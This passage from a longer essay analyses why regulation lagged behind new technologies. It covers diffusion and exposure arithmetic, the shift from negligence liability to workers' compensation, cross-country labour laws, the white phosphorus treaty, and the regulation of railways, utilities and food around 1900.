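*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first commercial use to common use. Suppose use grows in a straight line from nobody to everybody over T years, and a rule that fully prevents the harm arrives after L years. When the rule arrives, the share of people using the technology is L ÷ T. Plotted against time, use before the rule forms a triangle with base L and height L ÷ T, so:

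exposure before the rule = L² ÷ 2T

Exposure is measured in years of full use, each equivalent to everybody using the technology for one year without the rule. If diffusion takes 40 years and the rule takes 20, exposure is five years of full use. If diffusion takes 20 years instead, exposure doubles to ten. If diffusion and the rule both take 40 years, exposure quadruples to twenty. Doubling the delay adds more exposure than halving the diffusion time because each added year has more users than the one before.

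The formula holds only while L is no longer than T. After that, everybody already uses the technology, so each further year of delay adds one year of full use. Real diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve, so exposure starts lower and rises faster in the middle. Harm may also not be proportional to use, since new drivers may be more dangerous than experienced ones.

The most doubtful assumption is that L stays the same when diffusion speeds up. Suppose instead that lawmakers act once half the population uses the technology. Then L is half of T, and exposure is T ÷ 8. A technology that takes 40 years to spread causes five years of exposure, while one that takes 20 causes two and a half. Under this assumption, faster diffusion reduces the total harm because it gets lawmakers' attention sooner. Speed is a problem mainly when something other than adoption sets the timing of the response,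 such as the date of the next legislative session or the time needed to train inspectors. Polanyi's comparison of the two rates has the same implication.

The two models can be combined by assuming that a problem joins the legislature's queue on the day the technology first goes on sale. With random arrivals and r at 0.8, the average response takes five years, four of waiting and one of work. For a technology that takes 40 years to spread, exposure over those five years equals about 0.3 years of full use. With bursts, the average response takes eleven years and exposure rises to about 1.5 years. For a five-year response to allow as much exposure, the technology would have to spread in eight years, five times as fast. Other numbers could reverse the comparison. These figures also understate exposure somewhat because they use average delays, and a few very long waits would account for much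 of the total.

### When the right rule depends on another technology

*Interaction* means that the effects of one technology, or the right rule for it, depend on another. In the 1880s and 1890s, many electric trams returned their current to the power station through the rails and the ground. Telephone companies also used the ground to complete their circuits, so the tram current made their lines noisy. A judge could not decide what the tram company owed without knowing something about telephones, and the best answer depended partly on how much it would cost the telephone company to replace the ground with a second wire.

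The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of technologies. With n technologies there are n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so three technologies make three pairs and six make fifteen. Fewer pairs matter in practice, because some technologies, such as synthetic dyes and radio, had little to do with each other.

Technologies can interact whenever they are in use together, even if they arrived at different times. A rule for horse traffic might work for a century and then fail when cars appear. Interaction also calls for different remedies than simultaneous arrival does. Hiring more officials reduces a backlog, but if each new office deals with a single technology, nobody may be responsible for the tram current in the telephone wires. Sometimes, though, several technologies create the same problem, and a *technology-neutral rule*, which applies to a harm or a relationship whichever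 machine is involved, can deal with all of them.

Ogburn's wider theory makes the explanations harder to separate. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he held that the number of possible inventions grows with the number of things available to combine, so more technologies lead to faster invention. He also held that a change in one part of a society forces changes in connected parts. If he was right, a period with many new technologies will usually also have rapid invention and plenty of interaction.

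Institutions can also pass strain to one another. Polanyi describes how unemployment became a currency problem under the gold standard, which tied the value of money to gold. A government that borrowed to pay for relief risked weakening its currency, so it had to limit relief, and the pressure returned to workers and wages. He thought strain built up between 1879 and 1929 because it kept moving between markets, governments and currencies without anyone resolving it. This could happen in an ordinary depression with no new technology, so inventions may not explain every strain of the period.

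### What should we see if each explanation is right?

All these explanations predict delay, so a long delay is not much evidence for any one of them. They differ on where trouble should be worst and what should relieve it. The table also includes the argument from unequal political power, which Glaeser and Shleifer make about American courts.

| Explanation | Where the trouble should be worst | What should help |
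|---|---|---|
| Pace | Technologies that spread fastest, even if they arrive alone | Slower diffusion, or rules that take effect sooner |
| Simultaneity | Busy years at a shared bottleneck, even for slow or old technologies | More staff, or separate bodies for separate problems |
| Interaction | Technologies that share streets, wires or users, even if they arrived decades apart | Coordination between officials, or rules that cover several technologies |
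| Unequal political power | Problems where the people who would pay for a rule have much more influence than those it would protect | Votes, unions or publicity for the people harmed |

The most distinctive prediction of simultaneity is that unrelated problems should delay each other. If a legislature spends two sessions on railway rates, a bill on impure food should move more slowly, even if the food industry has changed little. If agencies are the bottleneck, they should carry out fewer inspections under older laws when they take on new duties.

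If speed is the main source of strain, institutions should respond adequately to a slow technology even in a decade when many others arrive, and struggle with a fast one even in a decade when few others do. The car and the telephone are a useful comparison within one country, because American households adopted the car much faster.

If the argument from power is right, bills that large firms want should pass quickly, while bills that would cost them money should stall in the same legislature and the same year, whatever the total workload. Reformers should often have a workable remedy long before they have the votes. A single new technology should be enough to cause trouble if its owners are rich, and adding expert staff should achieve little until the balance of influence changes.

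Comparing countries can only partly show what caused the delay. Britain, Germany and the United States met many of the same technologies at about the same time, so large differences in their responses would suggest that the technologies alone did not determine the delay. But the countries differed in both administrative capacity and who held power, and a country with fewer trained officials would have a higher r in the waiting model.

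Political influence can also produce what looks like overload. A company that gains from weak enforcement has a reason to lobby against funding for inspectors, and Knill and colleagues explain why politicians may not mind the shortage. An overworked railway commission is therefore weak evidence that simultaneous shocks caused the strain, unless there are also signs that legislators tried to give it enough staff.

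## How did labour law respond to accidents, long hours and child labour?

By 1914 most industrial countries had new rules on who paid for injuries at work, how long women could work and how young a child could start. Countries and American states adopted these rules at different times, so historians can look for what the early adopters had in common. The evidence is best for accidents, because legislatures replaced the whole system for dealing with them.

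### One claim under negligence liability

Suppose a man works at an unguarded circular saw in a New Jersey mill in 1909 and earns $14.83 a week, about the average American wage. The saw catches his arm and he dies of the injury, leaving a widow and two children aged eight and ten. The family is invented, but the rules and sums below are real.

Under negligence liability, the widow had to prove that the mill had failed to take due care and that this failure caused her husband's death. Due care included safe equipment, competent workmates and proper warnings, so the missing guard would help her case. But the mill could avoid paying if it proved any one of three defences.

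| Defence | What the employer had to show | How it might apply here |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of risk | The worker knew the danger and accepted it | He had seen that the guard was missing and kept working |
| Fellow servant | Another employee caused the accident | A workmate had taken the guard off |
| Contributory negligence | The worker's own carelessness played a part | He had reached across the moving blade |

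The defence of assumption of risk could be harsh on workers. In a case from Washington State, a coal miner asked for more timber to hold up the roof and went home when the foreman had none. He came back the next day, found there was still no timber, started work anyway and was hurt. On the usual reading of the defence, he had accepted the risk by going back. In 1902 the state's supreme court refused to apply the defence, because doing so would have let the employer profit from breaking a safety law.

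The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner have defended the old rules as efficient. They argue that a worker who knew a job was dangerous could demand higher pay and spend the extra on accident insurance. But insurers sold few such policies, since they could not easily tell which workers were bad risks. Most families relied on savings, which an accident early in a man's working life would soon exhaust.

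Few accident claims reached a judge. When a worker was killed, the obvious witnesses were his workmates, who could lose their jobs for testifying, and a final decision could take up to four years. In a Minnesota study of 1909–10, families and employers settled 89 per cent of fatal cases out of court.

*Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) combines samples of fatal accidents from five states. More than two-fifths of the families received nothing from the employer. Including those families, the average payment was 56 per cent of one year's earnings, which would be about $415 for the sawmill worker's widow. His lost future wages were worth ten to twenty times his annual pay. In a Pennsylvania sample from 1914, two-thirds of the families had accident expenses larger than anything the employer paid them. A few families elsewhere won large awards,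 so how much a family received depended a good deal on luck.

These figures do not prove that employers or judges ignored the law, because negligence liability was meant to compensate families only when the employer was at fault. Surveys of the time blamed employers for anywhere from 0.2 to 47.8 per cent of accidents. The law did influence settlements. At one Virginia coal company, managers paid every surviving accident victim whose case the company's lawyers thought it might lose, and only about half of the others. The small size of the payments is more damning, because a family with a good case should have recovered close to its lost wages, and hardly any did.

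Some help did not appear in these records. Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, a review of Fishback and Kantor's book, notes that nineteenth-century railways routinely gave new jobs to permanently disabled workers. This practice was valuable to the disabled workers but did not help the widows of men who had been killed.

### The same claim under workers' compensation

If the accident had happened after New Jersey's 1911 law took effect, the widow would have had to show only that it arose out of her husband's work, not that anyone was at fault. The employer would have owed her 45 per cent of her husband's wage, or $6.67 a week, for 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, value this at about $1,840 as a lump sum, or two and a half years' earnings.

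That was more than four times the average payment under negligence liability, but covered only about an eighth to a quarter of the lost wages. The widow also gave up the right to sue, and with it her small chance of a much larger award. About 3 per cent of families in the samples from Illinois and Pennsylvania, and up to 15.5 per cent in Minnesota, had done better under negligence liability than they would have under their states' later laws.

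Payment also became much more certain. In 1915 only 2.9 per cent of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4 per cent in Connecticut received nothing, usually because the accident had not happened at work or the worker had been drunk. A worker who survived an injury received at most two-thirds of his wage, after waiting three days to two weeks. Lawyers still argued over how badly he was hurt or what he had earned, and most states set up a commission to settle such disputes.

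An employer could now predict the cost of accidents fairly well:

expected benefit per worker = the sum, over each kind of accident, of its yearly probability × the value of its benefit

In manufacturing, about two workers per thousand died in accidents each year. Another ten suffered a permanent partial disability, such as the loss of a finger, and 120 had injuries that outlasted the waiting period for benefits. At New Jersey's rates, the expected benefit was $8.81 per worker a year, or 1.19 per cent of earnings, of which about $3.50 was for deaths.

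Neither this calculation nor the law's basic test depends on the type of machine. A worker could claim on the same terms for an injury from a steam-driven saw, an electric motor or a delivery lorry. Because workers' compensation was technology-neutral, legislators did not have to rewrite it when factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors.

Early workers' compensation laws did not cover all workers or all kinds of harm. Fishback notes in a separate summary that they left out farm workers, domestic servants, many railway workers and the staff of very small firms. They also covered accidents rather than disease. California began to compensate occupational diseases in 1915, but by 1939 only 23 states covered any of them. A chemical worker who could collect weekly payments after falling off a ladder might therefore get nothing for slow poisoning by fumes.

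### Why American states waited, then acted together

Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884 and made employers pay for it through associations for each industry. Britain's law of 1897 made employers directly liable, at first only in dangerous work such as mining and railways. Most American states passed their laws between 1911 and 1920, and 42 of the 48 had one by 1921, though Mississippi did not pass one until 1948.

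Kantor and Fishback, in *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation*, report that the state's labour bureau was already recommending payment to injured workers regardless of fault in 1892. The legislature passed a law in 1913. William Ogburn used this kind of delay as his main example of cultural lag, but the cause was political. For most of those years, neither employers nor unions wanted the reform. Employers were fairly content with rules that favoured them, and unions hoped to abolish employers' three legal defences so that more workers could win in court.

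The unions had some success. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, count seven states in 1900 with laws limiting employers' defences against injury claims by workers outside the railways, and 23 in 1911. Over the same years, the number of workplace accident cases in state supreme courts, excluding train accidents, rose from 154 to 490. Insurance premiums for accidents and employers' liability grew about three and a half times after inflation, though part of the increase came from employers buying more cover.

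By 1910 many employers preferred workers' compensation, with its fixed payments, to unpredictable lawsuits. Union leaders had also come to favour it, because lawsuits still left many injured workers with nothing, and lawyers and insurers kept much of what employers paid. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, endorsed workers' compensation in 1909, and the National Association of Manufacturers followed in 1911.

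To test this account, Fishback and Kantor asked why some states acted before others. They compared the averages for early, middle and late adopters, then used a hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that a state adopts a law in a given year if it has not already done so. The data include each state for every year from 1909 in which its legislature met, until it passed a law. The analysis can separate the influence of unions, for example, from that of large firms, even though both were often strong in the same states.

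| Went with earlier adoption | Little or no effect once other factors were held constant |
|---|---|
| A law limiting employers' defences | A more dangerous mix of manufacturing industries |
| More accident cases in the state supreme court | Adoption by competing states |
| Higher liability premiums relative to life insurance | State spending on labour issues |
| Stronger unions | Changes in party control |
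| More manufacturing, and larger and more productive firms | Other progressive laws |
| More votes for Theodore Roosevelt's 1912 campaign | Being in the South |

A law limiting the defences raised the chance of adoption in any one year by 7.9 percentage points. Union strength had the largest relative effect. Late adopters had a more dangerous mix of industries than early ones, with an average risk index of 1.98 against 1.35, so the amount of dangerous work does not explain which states went first. The timing seems to have depended on who had organised and what the old rules were costing them.

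The study measures danger by which industries a state had, not by how dangerous their machines had become, so new machinery could still have mattered within each industry. Industrial states with strong unions may also have passed both kinds of law for reasons the analysis does not capture. Because nearly all the states acted within ten years of one another, comparing them does little to explain why the whole country waited until 1911.

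A crowded agenda does not seem to have been the main obstacle to these laws. States passed them very quickly in the 1910s, when Americans were using more of the new technologies than in the 1890s. In 1910 Ohio's lower house passed a bill widening employers' liability as part of a compromise in which a bill on women's hours would not come to a vote. Legislators had traded one bill for the other, though from the dates alone it might look as if one labour problem had crowded out another.

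### Who gained, and who paid

Workers' compensation gave workers larger and more certain payments, employers predictable costs, and insurers new customers. Commercial insurers collected $114 million in workers' compensation premiums in 1920, up from none in 1911. That was nearly three times what Fishback and Kantor estimate they lost on the older liability policies. Insurers were happy with the reform as long as a state did not set up a competing fund.

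Many workers paid for their new workers' compensation benefits through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared hourly pay across states and years, controlling for prices, skill and other influences. A workers' compensation law was associated with a fall in hourly pay of 2.16 per cent in coal and 1.60 per cent in lumber. They found no clear change in the unionised building trades.

They also estimated that for each extra cent of expected benefit, pay fell by 1.72 cents in coal and 1.04 cents in lumber in their main model. Because insurance companies had expenses to cover, an employer paid about 1.67 cents in premiums to provide one cent of benefit. On these figures, coal operators passed the entire cost on to workers, and lumber companies passed on more than half.

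Unions probably protected their members from these cuts. But the evidence is weaker than the contrast between industries suggests, because when Fishback and Kantor compared union and non-union coalfields directly, the size of the difference depended on the form of the model. About nine in ten workers did not belong to a union.

Even a worker who paid for the whole benefit could have been better off, because he was in effect buying accident insurance that he could not easily have bought on his own. Households in states with the new laws kept much less money in reserve for emergencies, as one would expect if they felt safer.

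### Why the courts blocked private versions of the bargain

If both sides stood to gain, employers and workers might have made this bargain without legislation. Around 1900, employers commonly asked workers to give up the right to sue in exchange for fixed benefits. If the worker had signed before the accident, American judges generally held that the contract was against public policy and refused to enforce it. Twenty-eight states had statutes to the same effect, though many covered only railways. The fear was that workers who had not yet been hurt would give up their rights for too little.

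Judges allowed a worker to choose after the accident between a company's benefits and a lawsuit, provided the employer had contributed enough to the fund. This was a poor deal for the employer, because workers with strong cases would still sue, while those with weak cases would take benefits they could not have won in court. Of 461 company funds that federal officials examined in 1908, only 140 received any money from the employer. New Hampshire's first workers' compensation law gave workers the same choice after an accident, and only 19 employers joined.

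The bargain therefore depended on both sides being bound in advance, which in the United States required a statute. English judges enforced contracts made in advance, yet Parliament still passed a compensation law, so the courts' attitude cannot be the only reason legislatures acted. American unions also preferred to bargain over benefits through the legislature, where they had more influence than a single worker had with his employer.

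### *Ives* and *Lochner*

Judges could strike down new labour laws. In 1910 New York made workers' compensation compulsory in especially dangerous jobs. The state's highest court held the law unconstitutional in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911). The judges reasoned that making employers pay for accidents that were not their fault took the employers' property without due process of law. Courts also struck down early compensation laws for miners in Maryland and Montana.

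Legislators soon worked around *Ives*. Most states made their new laws voluntary, but an employer who stayed out could no longer use any of the three old defences before a jury. New York amended its constitution and passed another compulsory law in 1913, which the United States Supreme Court upheld in 1917. *Ives* therefore changed the form of American laws and delayed New York's by about three years. Maryland passed a general law ten years after the one that the courts struck down, and Montana did so after six years.

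New York limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner fined for breaking the limit, appealed. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four, holding that it interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to agree their own terms. The majority did not accept that baking was unhealthy enough to justify a limit.

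*Lochner* did not block every hours law. The Supreme Court had upheld an eight-hour day for Utah miners in 1898, and in 1908 it upheld a ten-hour day for women in Oregon. Reformers therefore had good reason to concentrate on miners, women and children, whom judges were more willing to see as needing protection. *Lochner* is also in some tension with the accident cases, since judges who refused to enforce a worker's promise not to sue were themselves limiting freedom of contract.

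Baking was an ancient trade, and Lochner v. New York did not depend on any new machine, so a faster legal response to electricity or motor cars would not have helped Lochner's bakers.

### Five laws across countries

Laws on hours, child labour and factory inspection spread across Europe and the Americas over several generations. *Riding the Wave of Trade* (Huberman and Meissner, 2009) collects the dates when 22 countries adopted five kinds of labour law. The order of adoption varied, as six of the countries show.

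| | Factory inspection | Minimum age of 12 | No night work for women | Eleven-hour day for women | Accident compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1833 | 1901 | 1844 | 1850 | 1897 |
| Germany | 1853 | 1853 | 1891 | 1891 | 1884 |
| France | 1874 | 1871 | 1892 | 1892 | 1898 |
| Switzerland | 1877 | 1833 | 1894 | 1894 | 1911 |
| Italy | 1906 | 1907 | 1907 | None by 1914 | 1898 |
| United States | 1893 | 1889 | 1913 | 1892 | 1911 |

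The German dates of 1853 refer to Prussia, and the American dates are the years by which ten states had reached the standard. Using the ten most populous states instead moves the American date for factory inspection from 1893 to 1911. Britain led on inspection and women's hours but was late to ban children under twelve from factories. Several of these laws came decades before electric power, in response to conditions in the older textile mills.

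Huberman and Meissner argue that labour laws spread partly through trade, as well as through the usual explanation that countries passed them as their people grew richer and gained the vote. The usual explanation does not fit Russia well, because Russia was poor and undemocratic but had factory inspectors from 1882. A country that raised its standards could threaten to shut out goods from a trading partner that had not. The threat worked best against sellers of specialised goods, such as Swiss silks and clocks, who could not easily find other buyers. It worked less well against Canadian wheat farmers, who could sell elsewhere at the world price.

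Switzerland put off stricter labour laws for years because its textile manufacturers feared foreign competition. It accepted limits on women's hours and night work during a trade war with France in the 1890s, after France and Germany had passed similar limits. In a 1904 treaty, France got Italy to promise better labour laws and in return gave Italian migrants in France the same benefits as French workers.

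To test the argument more widely, Huberman and Meissner studied pairs of countries in each year from 1881 to 1913. Italy and France, for example, score zero for 1905, because Italy adopted none of the French laws it lacked. They score one for 1907, when Italy banned night work for women, as France had done in 1892. Once a country has every law that its partner has, the pair leaves the data. In about 9 per cent of the 2,725 observations, the country adopted at least one law that its partner already had.

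They then asked whether catching up was more likely when trade between the two countries was easier. They measured the barriers between countries A and B as:

trade cost = [(home sales in A × home sales in B) ÷ (exports from A to B × exports from B to A)]^(1 ÷ 2(σ − 1)) − 1

Here σ, set at 11, measures how readily buyers switch between home and foreign goods. If each country sells 100 at home and exports 1 to the other, the trade cost is about 0.58, equivalent to a tariff of 58 per cent. If exports rise to 4 in each direction, the trade cost falls to about 0.38.

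On their main estimate, a fall of that size raises the yearly chance of catching up by about 1.6 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it runs against the common fear that trade lowers labour standards. Wealthier countries and those where more people voted were also more likely to catch up, though these two results were no longer statistically significant when Huberman and Meissner calculated the margins of error differently.

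Trade had a clear effect on factory inspection and accident compensation laws, which governments thought cheap, but no clear effect on limits to women's and children's work, which governments thought expensive and adopted mainly for domestic reasons. It also had no clear effect in the Americas and Australia, where voter turnout mattered more. At least one country weakened its existing law. In 1891 Finland lengthened the working day for children aged twelve to fourteen from six and a half hours to eight and a half, after exporters complained that they were losing business.

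The study compares dates of adoption, so it treats strong and weak laws alike. Neighbours that traded heavily may also have responded to the same ideas, although the result held when Huberman and Meissner controlled for distance and shared borders. They did not include accident rates or the spread of any technology, so the study cannot show whether new machines added to the pressure.

### The ban on white phosphorus

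Factories had used white phosphorus since the 1830s to make cheap matches that would strike on any rough surface. Its fumes could destroy workers' jawbones, a disease known as "phossy jaw" that doctors had described by the 1840s. Finland and Denmark banned white phosphorus in the 1870s, but a country with a large match industry risked losing business to foreign factories if it acted alone.

Two developments made wider action easier. In 1898 French chemists patented a much safer compound for matches that could be struck on any rough surface, so manufacturers could abandon white phosphorus without giving up the most convenient kind of match. In 1900 European reformers founded the International Association for Labour Legislation, which did the preparatory work for a treaty. Seven governments signed it at Berne in 1906 and agreed to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches.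 The import ban stopped foreign factories from undercutting those that had switched.

Britain passed its own ban in 1908. The United States did not join the treaty, partly because many lawyers doubted that Congress could forbid a manufacturing process. In 1912 Congress instead taxed the matches so heavily that nobody could make them profitably.

The treaty came about seventy years after the first factories opened and sixty after doctors identified the disease. Neither ignorance of the danger nor the speed of technological change can explain most of that delay. Later chemistry made the problem easier to solve. But this was an unusually simple case, with one small industry, one recognisable disease and a good substitute. At the same meeting, governments signed a treaty against night work for women, which affected far more employers and addressed a problem with no such technical solution.

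### Did the laws change working conditions?

Workers' compensation clearly changed who received money after an accident, but its effect on safety was mixed. In theory, employers who have to pay for every injury will try to prevent more of them, while workers who can count on benefits may take a little less care. The studies that Fishback and Kantor cite found that fatal accident rates fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining. They suggest that preventing accidents cost mine owners more than manufacturers, which is plausible, since miners often worked in small groups out of a foreman's sight.

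Laws on child labour and hours probably did less than their supporters hoped. Huberman and Meissner report that many firms already met the new standards before the laws passed. They cite Carolyn Moehling's research on American child labour laws, which historians often use as evidence that such laws had little effect. As families grew richer, fewer of them needed their children's wages, so child labour could fall while support for a ban rose. Well-run firms might welcome a rule that cost them nothing and raised costs for competitors who employed more children.

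Belgium may be an exception. In *The 100-year Welfare State?*, Huberman (2014) argues that its labour laws made cheap labour scarcer, which pushed firms towards machinery and more specialised products. By 1900 Belgian companies were selling trams to forty destinations. The timing is consistent with his argument, but foreign demand for trams was growing anyway, and evidence from one country is not enough to separate the two causes.

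Enforcement varied as well. Italy had most of the same laws as Sweden and Germany, but just before the First World War it had only about one factory inspector for every 51,700 workers, compared with one for every 10,800 in Germany and one for every 4,400 in Sweden.

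## How did regulation of railways, electricity, telephones, food and cars develop?

Workers' compensation replaced lawsuits over injuries with a fixed scale of payments. For railways, power companies and food manufacturers, legislatures more often set up a commission or a corps of inspectors. Farmers could already sue railways they thought had overcharged them, and families could sue if bad meat made them ill. Glaeser and Shleifer built a model to explain why lawsuits were no longer enough.

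### Why a large firm might defeat a court but not an inspector

Suppose a railway can fit better brakes at a cost of C per unit of traffic, or S × C in total for S units. The brakes lower the chance of an accident from P₁ to P₂. They are worth fitting because the harm they prevent exceeds their cost.

A government can push the railway to fit brakes in three ways. Under strict liability, the railway pays for every accident, however careful it was. Under negligence liability, it pays only if it had not fitted them. Under regulation, an inspector checks the trains and fines the railway if the brakes are missing, even if there has been no accident. The inspector catches a violation with probability p, which Glaeser and Shleifer assume is higher than P₁.

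The penalty has to be large enough that skipping the brakes costs more than fitting them. The smallest penalties that work are:

- strict liability: S × C ÷ (P₁ − P₂)
- negligence liability: S × C ÷ P₁
- regulation: S × C ÷ p

Courts need large penalties because accidents are rare. An inspector can manage with smaller ones because missing brakes are easier to catch.

But the railway can also spend money on avoiding the penalty. It might bribe a judge, drag out the case for years or threaten an official's career. Call the cost of doing this X. If the penalty is larger than X, the railway spends X and escapes. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that X stays the same as the firm grows, while the necessary penalties rise with S. Regulation therefore works where both kinds of liability fail if:

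C ÷ p < X ÷ S < C ÷ P₁

For example, let C be $1, P₁ 10 per cent, P₂ 5 per cent, p 50 per cent and X $50,000.

| Size of firm (S) | Penalty under strict liability | Penalty under negligence | Penalty under regulation | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | All three |
| 4,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | Negligence and regulation |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | Regulation only |
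| 30,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | Nothing |

For the largest firm, Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that the government should leave the matter alone, since any rule would only lead to bribery.

Regulation also wastes some money, because the inspector cannot tell which firms would be just as safe without a precaution and so requires it of all of them. If the precaution costs C per unit of output, it lowers the probability of an accident from P₁ to P₂ at some firms, while a share π of firms gain nothing from it. With D as the harm from an accident per unit of output, regulation beats doing nothing only when (1 − π) × (P₁ − P₂) × D is greater than C. When D is $40 and a quarter of firms gain nothing, the left side is $1.50, which is more than C, so regulation is worth having. If three-fifths gain nothing, it is $0.80, which is less than C, and the rule does more harm than good.

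The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 comes close to what the model describes. Congress required American railways to fit automatic couplers and power brakes, with a penalty of $100 for each violation. An inspector could check whether a wagon had the right coupler before anyone was injured.

Firms did grow. Glaeser and Shleifer cite Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard, who noted in 1888 that a modest Boston railway had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. Mergers turned 1,800 large industrial firms into about 170 between 1895 and 1904, according to Leonard's *Progressive Era Origins of the Regulatory State and the Economist as Expert* (2015). But Glaeser and Shleifer admit that firms had become large enough to justify regulation years and possibly decades before it arrived. They suggest that reform had to wait until enough voters worked for large companies, lived in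 cities or shipped goods by rail.

The weakest part of the model is its treatment of influence. It considers one duty and one penalty, but a railway dealt with the same commission for decades and could spread the cost of winning it over across hundreds of decisions. Glaeser and Shleifer also assume that judges and regulators are equally hard to corrupt, though they think career regulators were probably harder. If regulators were easier to corrupt, the advantage of regulation could disappear.

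### How the Interstate Commerce Commission got its powers

American states tried to control railways before Congress did. In the 1870s farmers' movements in the West and South won state laws on freight rates, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). In 1886, however, the Court barred states from regulating traffic that crossed state lines, so only Congress could regulate it.

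Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the following February. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* reproduces the text. Rates had to be "reasonable and just", and railways had to publish them and give ten days' notice of any increase. A railway could not charge more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line in similar circumstances. The act also banned pooling, in which competitors shared traffic or earnings. Five commissioners would oversee these rules. No more than three could belong to the same party, and none could own railway shares.

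Congress did not say whether the commissioners could set rates themselves. In May 1894 the commissioners ordered more than twenty railway and steamship companies to cut their rates from Cincinnati and Chicago to southern cities such as Atlanta and Birmingham. The companies ignored the order, and the commission had to sue.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the companies in 1897. It held that judges could decide whether a past rate was reasonable, but that setting future rates was a legislative power, and that Congress would not have handed over so large a power without saying so. Justice David Brewer quoted several state laws to show how legislatures worded such a grant. Georgia's law, for example, told its commissioners to "make reasonable and just rates", but Congress had used no such phrase.

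Railways won all but one of sixteen Supreme Court cases on the commission's rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. In the 1897 case, the Court had a fair argument about what the act said, although Glaeser and Shleifer might take the overall record as a sign that courts favoured the powerful. Congress could have answered the Court's argument with a single sentence, but took nine years to do so.

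The Hepburn Act of June 1906 finally let the commission set maximum rates, but only after a hearing at which it found the existing rate unreasonable. David Gordon explains in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* that Congress gave no standard for a reasonable rate, so judges continued to apply their own rule that a railway must earn a fair return on its property. But railways now had to go to court to escape an order, whereas before the commission had to go to court to enforce one.

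### From railways to gas, electricity and telephones

Gas and electric companies needed permission to dig up the streets, so cities were the first to regulate them. A city and a company signed a franchise, a contract that usually ran for twenty to fifty years and set a maximum price. These maximums soon had little effect. In 1867, for example, Cleveland forbade a gas company to charge more than $3 per thousand cubic feet, but by the early 1870s the company was charging only $2, because gas had become cheaper to make and prices in general had fallen (Troesken 2006, *Regime Change and Corruption*).

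Chicago's gas companies went through almost every form of control in turn. Troesken (1994), in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, traces their prices per thousand cubic feet. A cheaper way of making gas brought in new competitors, and the price fell from $2.38 in 1881 to $1.25 in 1884. This price war did more for consumers than any regulator later did, but it did not last. The companies tried to combine, and in 1897 they got a state law that made mergers easier and kept out newcomers. In 1900 the city ordered a cut from $1.00 to 75 cents, but a federal court held that the city had no power to set prices. The state granted that power in 1905, and the price fell to 85 cents the next year. Illinois moved control to a state commission in 1913, and Troesken finds evidence that the companies lobbied for this to escape the city council.

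Alternating current gave states another reason to take over regulation from local councils. Early power stations used direct current, which lost so much voltage over distance that each station served only a small area. Alternating current travelled much further, so one large plant could supply several towns. Lyon and Wilson calculate in *Capture or contract?* (2012) that by 1917 an efficient plant produced enough electricity for about a third of the people in an average state. Without state regulation, a company of that size might have had to bargain with dozens of councils.

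Massachusetts had created a state electricity commission by 1887, but its powers were limited. Wisconsin and Georgia followed in 1907, and another 22 states between 1911 and 1915. By 1928 every state except Delaware had a public utility commission, according to Novak's *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (2023). These commissions could set prices and standards of service, inspect a company's accounts and decide whether it could build a new plant.

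State legislators modelled their regulation of gas, electricity and telephones on their railway commissions. The model transferred well because these businesses had much the same duties as railways. In 1911 the lawyer Bruce Wyman listed four duties that applied to any such business: serve everyone who applies, provide adequate facilities, charge reasonable prices and treat similar customers alike. A commission that already had accountants and a procedure for hearings could therefore take on a new industry without waiting for a new body of law.

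Telephones show the limits of this approach. Indiana capped telephone charges by statute in 1885, and the company responded by withdrawing service from parts of the state until legislators repealed the cap in 1889. In 1910 Congress put interstate telephone service under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was busy with railways and decided very few telephone cases. Congress moved telephone regulation to a new Federal Communications Commission in 1934.

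### Britain's early law on electric light

Britain regulated electricity almost at once. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 allowed the Board of Trade, the government's commerce department, to license suppliers and limit their prices. Parliament remembered how gas companies had used their local monopolies, so it also gave local councils the right to buy an electric company after 21 years. The council would pay only what the equipment was then worth, with nothing for future profits.

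Investors disliked these terms. A company that installed a generator in its eighteenth year had three years to earn back whatever the council would not pay for. Few companies used their licences. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years, and more companies then began to build. Historians disagree about how much the 1882 law was to blame for the slow start, since Britain also had cheap gas and a speculative boom in electrical shares had just collapsed. Parliament passed the law in the same year as the first large power stations, but it could still be a bad one because legislators had little idea yet of what a power company would cost to run.

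### Food and drugs

In the late nineteenth century, chemists made it much easier for manufacturers to stretch or colour food without ordinary shoppers noticing. Marc Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, describes the result as a "lemons problem", in which buyers who cannot tell pure food from adulterated food will not pay extra for purity, so honest producers lose business. Reputation offers little protection when customers cannot detect adulteration even after eating the food.

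Britain regulated food and drugs before the US Congress did. Its Sale of Food and Drugs Act of 1875 relied on local analysts who tested samples. In the United States, consumers and makers of traditional foods won laws in several states. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, after journalists exposed dangerous patent medicines.

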